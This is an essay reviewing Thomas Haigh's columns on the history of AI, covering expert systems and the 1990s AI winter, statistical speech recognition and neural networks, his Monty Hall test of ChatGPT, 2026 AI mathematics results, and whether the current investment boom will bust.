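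DEC could not finish XCON. It kept finding new work for the program, and each round of additions made the rules harder to follow. When John McDermott's team rewrote XCON in 1980, they cut it from about 750 rules to 500, but by December it had 850. A database company could sell the same program to every customer, and the customers already had records to put in it. But an expert system came without rules, so someone had to get them from a specialist and keep them up to date as the business changed.

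The analyst behind Software Memories also blames the difficulty of debugging rules and adds that the products could not learn from data. He recalls that Teknowledge, the most hyped vendor, demonstrated its software with a wine adviser of about 40 rules and said it lacked the resources for anything more serious.

Hardware was part of the problem too. MIT researchers had founded two companies to sell expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main AI language. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, an anonymous page without references, says cheaper general-purpose workstations undercut them. This is plausible because Lisp also did badly elsewhere. MCC used Lisp for 70% of its computer-aided design programs between 1985 and 1988, but none of its member companies adopted it.

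### What shrank

Haigh's November 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM* describes the AI winter, when investors stopped funding startups. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to its lowest point around 1999. By 2010, books used the phrase "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, and use of "expert systems" had fallen faster. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

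Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers. A 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, though with only nine hours of lectures. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers did suffer, because their jobs depended on grants. Haigh gives no grant totals, so the evidence on research funding is as limited here as it was for the 1970s.

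### How IBM replaced rules with text

Speech recognition is the best example of what was happening outside the AI label. A computer transcribing speech makes many mistakes if it tries to identify each sound separately, and fewer if it can favor words that make sense together. Most AI researchers thought this required knowledge about the world. A favorite example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify "flies" as a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program would need the knowledge that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

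In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which wanted new uses for its mainframes, tried counting words instead. In simplified form, the program gives each candidate word a score:

score = P(sound | word) × P(word | previous word)

The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if the speaker said the word. The second is how often the word follows the one before it in a large body of text. Suppose a speaker says "to write". "Write" and "right" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both. If the training text contains "to" 10,000 times, followed by "write" 200 times and "right" twice, the second factor is 0.02 for "write" and 0.0002 for "right". The program therefore favors "write" by 100 to 1 without having been given a rule about verbs.

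To improve its speech recognition system, IBM needed more text, whereas John McDermott had to find a specialist who could explain what was wrong with XCON. Jelinek joked that the IBM system improved every time he fired a linguist. Text was hard to find before the web, and the company's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence.

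IBM extended the approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research. Dictation software for home computers appeared by the end of the 1990s, and Apple's Siri assistant followed in 2011.

Lenat was still arguing the opposite in 1995. He wrote that a program could not use statistics to determine whether "pen" means an enclosure or a writing tool in "The box is in the pen". He was right about simple counts of neighboring words. But a dictation program does not need to distinguish the two meanings, so statistical methods were good enough to make a dictation product.

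### Probability and neural networks

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into AI in a different way and continued to call his work AI. (Haigh places him at Berkeley, which appears to be a mistake.) Early AI programs mostly treated statements as true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated it from arbitrary rules. According to Lenat, builders ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place of one rule's number so that the rule would narrowly beat another.

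Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book, link causes to their effects and recalculate every probability when new evidence arrives. If the grass is wet, rain becomes more likely. If the sprinkler then turns out to have been on, rain becomes less likely again, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave such methods special attention in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which soon became the standard textbook.

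Neural networks came back mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. Extra layers of adjustable connections removed the limits that Minsky and Papert had found in the perceptron, but researchers then needed a way to decide which connections to change after a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized a method called backpropagation. It compares the network's output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

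Like IBM's method, this needed a lot of data and computing power. Bell Labs had both, and trained networks to read handwritten digits using examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 its system went into commercial machines that read checks. Neural networks nevertheless remained marginal until the 2010s, and researchers working on them preferred to call their work machine learning or deep learning. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee and found few who were interested. A year later AlexNet, which Hinton built with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily beat every other entry in the ImageNet image recognition contest. It ran on cheap graphics processors, and a new rush of investment followed.

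### Whether "winter" is the right word

The case for calling this period a winter is that people who worked under the name AI saw their companies close or change business, their conferences shrink, and fewer jobs open to their students. Haigh is also consistent, since he rejected a 1970s winter partly because membership of the ACM's AI group had grown and books used the phrase "artificial intelligence" more often, and similar measures fell in the 1990s.

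But backpropagation, Bayesian networks and statistical language processing all spread during the supposed AI winter, and today's systems draw far more on them than on expert systems. Haigh thinks the slump helped, because the loss of faith in older approaches made room for new ones. The chart of phrases in books also exaggerates the damage, since it shows a decline when researchers switch from "AI" to "machine learning", even if their work stays the same.

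"Winter" fairly describes what happened to the AI label and the people who depended on it, but it is misleading about research as a whole. More money for AI in 1995 might well have gone to the symbolic methods that still dominated the field's main association. Neural network researchers also had to wait for cheaper computing and larger datasets, which AI grants alone would not have provided.

The slump may not have reached far beyond the United States and Britain. Haigh cites a 2018 article by Y. Shin for evidence that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, a period the article's title calls a "spring". He warns that English-language histories have treated AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project, so there may be other exceptions that historians have missed.

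## What the columns say about the current boom

For decades, AI programs that impressed people in the laboratory disappointed them outside it. Haigh thinks this changed in the 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, his fifth column in *Communications of the ACM*, he writes that the surprises were suddenly "coming on the upside". DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, built the first program to play the board game Go at the highest level, and then applied neural networks to protein folding.

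Companies also packaged the techniques into code libraries and cloud services, which programmers could use with only a vague idea of what was inside. Haigh blames the expert systems collapse largely on customers who could not develop the skills to use the products. If he is right, the current boom lacks one of the main weaknesses of the 1980s boom.

### Two eras in a table

Haigh's table sets 20th-century AI beside 21st-century AI. Some rows barely differ. AI is still hyped ("hugely" then, "spectacularly" now) and still needs the fastest computers. The label still covers an arbitrary collection of technologies, and their connection to cognition is still loose. The other rows, slightly condensed, record what changed:

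| | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mostly academic | Mostly commercial |
| Money | Government | Investors |
| Method | Symbols and heuristic search | Neural networks and statistical prediction |
| Knowledge | People write explicit rules | The system trains itself on a mass of data |
| Practical use | Rare outside the lab | Wide, on big technology companies' platforms |
| Usual criticism | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased, in the hands of a few oligarchs |

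The 20th-century column covers only work labeled AI, so it leaves out Bell Labs' check-reading networks and IBM's dictation software. It also understates private funding. In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) cites estimates that companies and investors put about $1 billion into expert systems in 1985 alone.

Haigh makes both criticisms in the last row. He worries about energy use and about a few very rich men making decisions for everyone else, and he ends by wondering whether he is really afraid of Elon Musk rather than AI. But he spends much of the column on the older complaint that the technology cannot do what its sellers promise.

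### Why an old name came back

During the 2010s, discussion of "machine learning" overtook discussion of "artificial intelligence" and even of "computer science", according to Haigh's Google Ngram chart. Many people in machine learning disliked the older term, which they associated with failed ideas. Yet by 2021 the AI label was back and more prominent than ever. Haigh finds it odd that companies gave new technology a name from 1955, because the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names.

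Haigh uses popular culture to explain why large language models came to be called artificial intelligence. "Large language model" sounds technical, whereas everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels. The name made it easier to believe that chatbots were on their way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. Textbook writers had backed away from that goal when the early predictions failed. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, for example, defined AI modestly as getting computers to do things that people still did better. (Haigh's quotation has "machines" where the sense requires "people".) By 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI was predicting AGI within four or five years, and Musk within one or two.

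The explanation is plausible, but Haigh cites no record of anyone choosing the name for this reason. OpenAI has had "AI" in its name since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and its founders said they wanted to build general intelligence, so the name may simply have described their aim. McCarthy's motives in 1955 were similarly mixed.

Haigh is also suspicious of the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts, many of them senior managers, warned that AI might cause human extinction. He calls it "critihype", science studies scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that makes a product seem more important. This might explain why a company would welcome such a warning, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is correct.

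Haigh is more convincing about how the name affects users. Computers in science fiction are cold but accurate, so people expected ChatGPT to look things up and report the facts. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, submitted a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too.

### The two-door puzzle

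A large language model builds its answer one word at a time, choosing a plausible next word at each step. IBM's speech group gave its program much the same task in the 1970s, with far less text to learn from. Haigh argues that a system built this way mostly recombines what people have already written and is unlikely to have new ideas. It will be right about the days of the week, because its training text is full of them. Asked about something rarer, it produces a sentence that sounds right but may be wrong. Haigh calls these models "engines of bullshit", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as confident talk by someone with no interest in whether it is true.

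Enthusiasts had pointed to the models' high exam scores. Haigh replies that classic problems and their solutions appear throughout the training data, so a model can give the right answer without working it out. He altered the Monty Hall problem to test whether models were reasoning or recalling.

In the original puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Door 1 had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and still does, because the host could always find a goat to reveal. Door 2 therefore has the remaining 2/3, and the player should switch. ChatGPT explained this correctly.

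Haigh then wrote six versions, each a word or two different, in which switching does not improve the odds. One has only two doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind the other. The player picks door 1 and the host opens door 2 to reveal the goat. The car must be behind door 1:

P(car behind door 1) = 1

P(car behind door 2) = 0

The player should stay, but ChatGPT recommended switching to door 2, where the goat was in plain view. It claimed that the chance of the car being there had risen to 1, against 1/2 for door 1. It also got the other five wrong, advising a switch each time.

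Haigh ran this test in 2024. He does not name the version of ChatGPT or say how often he asked each question, but six failures of the same kind are good evidence that ChatGPT was matching his wording to a memorized puzzle. They are weaker evidence about its reasoning in general, because he chose a problem so famous that ChatGPT was unusually likely to give the standard answer, and people also get trick questions wrong when they think they recognize them. Giving the same six puzzles to a newer model would show little, since Haigh has published them with the answers and they may now be in the training data.

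### What language models did next

Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it". As a judgment on language models in general, this has turned out to be wrong.

QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. But somebody already knows the answers to benchmark problems. New research is a better test of Haigh's claim because there is no published solution to recombine.

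One such result concerns minimum spanning trees, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one without random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in November 2026. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

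The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his written statement that he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of an argument follows logically from earlier ones.

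The next day, volunteers and developers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and the logic passed several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages.

Alpöge guided Claude's work for months, according to press coverage summarized in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he chose the route from a simpler setting to the full problem and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The spanning tree paper is therefore the clearer case of a model having the ideas. People also cannot yet read the Riemann proof, since written versions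 ran to more than 250,000 pages. But human experts have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Haigh had mentioned the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", a 2021 paper's phrase for systems that repeat patterns without understanding them. Torres lists Aaronson's post about the proof, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

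Haigh's argument was a poor guide because he inferred what a model could not do from how it produces text, one plausible word after another. But the task of predicting text does not determine what a network learns in order to do it well. Since 2024, developers have also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers rather than plausible ones.

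A narrower version of Haigh's view is better supported. He expected chatbots to become front ends for systems that work by different methods, and Lean is one such system. It follows explicit rules of logic, as the Logic Theorist did in 1956, but it only checks proofs. A person or another system still has to find them.

Haigh's complaint about reliability also still partly holds. He wrote that, for anyone who cares about accuracy, checking ChatGPT's output takes more work than writing the answer from trusted sources. In formal mathematics a computer does most of the checking, but no program exists that can do the same for legal briefs or history columns.

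Haigh's remark that truly autonomous cars "remain elusive" is also out of date. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). They do not yet go everywhere, and in November 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides across the United States after several cars drove into a construction closure. Haigh was more accurate about the timetables, as later figures confirm. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, counted 95 public promises about self-driving with a target year, of which companies had kept six.

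### Railroads and Cisco

Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype. Railroads transformed the United States in the second half of the 19th century, but excited European investors paid for far too many of them, and in the 1880s J.P. Morgan bought up the struggling industry cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It now has higher sales and profits than it had then, but it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies when Haigh wrote.

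The arithmetic behind this is simple. A share price is the profit per share multiplied by whatever investors will pay for each dollar of profit. Suppose they pay $100 at the height of a boom and $20 some years later, while profits double. The new price is

2 × 20/100 = 0.4

of the old one. The company has done very well, and anyone who bought at the top has lost 60%.

Haigh's claim that investors in the hottest areas are "always" disappointed is too strong. People who bought Cisco early in the 1990s made a great deal of money, and some booms do not end in a crash. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, looked at about 200 booms that needed large physical construction, from bicycle factories to nuclear power. Three in four ended in a bust, in which shares typically fell 58% within three years of the peak.

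The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and profits of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These sales are real, but railroad suppliers presumably also had good years during the overbuilding. Nvidia's revenue is what other companies spend on building data centers, so it does not show whether those companies will earn the money back.

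Warren and Gildea use a more direct measure, estimating that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. In past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers. To cover the centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would need to grow 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level. That is possible, but a bad year would make it hard to achieve.

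The Bank of England is more worried about where the money comes from. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Shareholders can lose their money without much harm to anyone else, but when borrowers default, the losses can spread to lenders who never meant to invest in AI.

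Companies that use AI have shown less benefit from it than companies that sell chips. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Haigh had written that few if any companies had demonstrated major cost savings from generative AI. Because McKinsey counted even small effects, its survey gives little reason to think he was wrong about that, even though the models have improved greatly since.

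Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year, but Huxiu reports that its market value fell by 46% in seven weeks in the fall of 2026. If that figure is right, some of the disappointment has already happened.

### Whether another winter could follow

Haigh forecasts losses for investors, but he neither forecasts nor rules out a collapse in research. A fall in share prices is different from an AI winter. After investors lost money on railroads and the internet, people kept using both and engineers kept improving them.

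His history nevertheless gives a reason, which he does not spell out as a rule, to be wary of the winter analogy. Two collapses look like a cycle, and people naturally ask when the third is due. If the 1970s collapse did not happen, there was only one, and it had particular causes, such as the cost of writing and maintaining rules by hand. It would be a mistake to go further and dismiss winters altogether. A summary of a January 2026 interview with Haigh, TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, lists as its first takeaway that the AI winter is "mostly a myth". That cannot be squared with his columns, which describe a slump lasting two decades. (TWiT labels the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed.)

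Senator accepts that both AI winters happened and thinks the second has lessons for today. He thinks researchers should be careful about what they claim, treat an AI technique as one component of a larger system, and start from a customer's problem rather than look for a use for the technology. He points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a good diagnostic program saved doctors little time. This might also help explain why so few companies see an effect of AI on their profits.

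Senator also gives a reason why the comparison may fail. Buyers of expert systems had to interview specialists before the product could do anything, whereas a language model already contains a lot of knowledge from the internet, though some of it is wrong.

Haigh sees three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", funding disappears and researchers avoid the term AI, as happened after the expert systems boom. In "realism", which he hopes for, enthusiasm fades slowly and the technology becomes an ordinary tool. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. But his examples fit more than one category. Rule-based processing became an ordinary feature of Oracle's databases after the expert systems bust, and the internet transformed the world despite the crash of 2000. His Cisco example shows that a technology's success or failure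 does not determine how its investors fare.

In *The end of the winters*, the blogger Carlos Fenollosa (2025) thinks a new AI winter is "pretty much impossible". He argues that earlier crashes left researchers with mostly useless models, while today's models would remain valuable for decades even if they never improved. In his view, if money ran short, researchers would make smaller and more efficient models, and cheaper chips would benefit everyone else.

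Fenollosa is probably right that people would not stop using language models. But usefulness did not protect the industry in the 1980s. The market for expert systems collapsed even though XCON saved its owner tens of millions of dollars a year. Fenollosa also compares data centers to railroads, which outlasted their bankrupt owners, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, while track lasts for decades.

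Research may also be more vulnerable to a crash than Fenollosa suggests. Haigh notes that IBM and Bell Labs once funded basic research much as a university would, but most leading technology companies now fund only work directly connected to possible products. In the 1980s, a government agency could keep paying for speech recognition research while startups failed. Companies now pay for most of the expensive work, and much of their money comes from investors and lenders who could all lose confidence at once.

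Fenollosa proposes the term "AI autumn" for the milder slump he expects. He believes he coined it, but Roland and Shiman used it in 2002.

There may be no general slump. Huxiu found that funding for office automation fell by 86% in two years and funding for computer vision by 67%, but total private investment in AI never stayed down by half for long, because investors moved on to the next technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1990s, when by Haigh's account investors stopped funding AI startups, but for recent years it fits his idea of AI as a brand well. He similarly observes that Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa voice assistant while investors' enthusiasm for generative AI kept growing.
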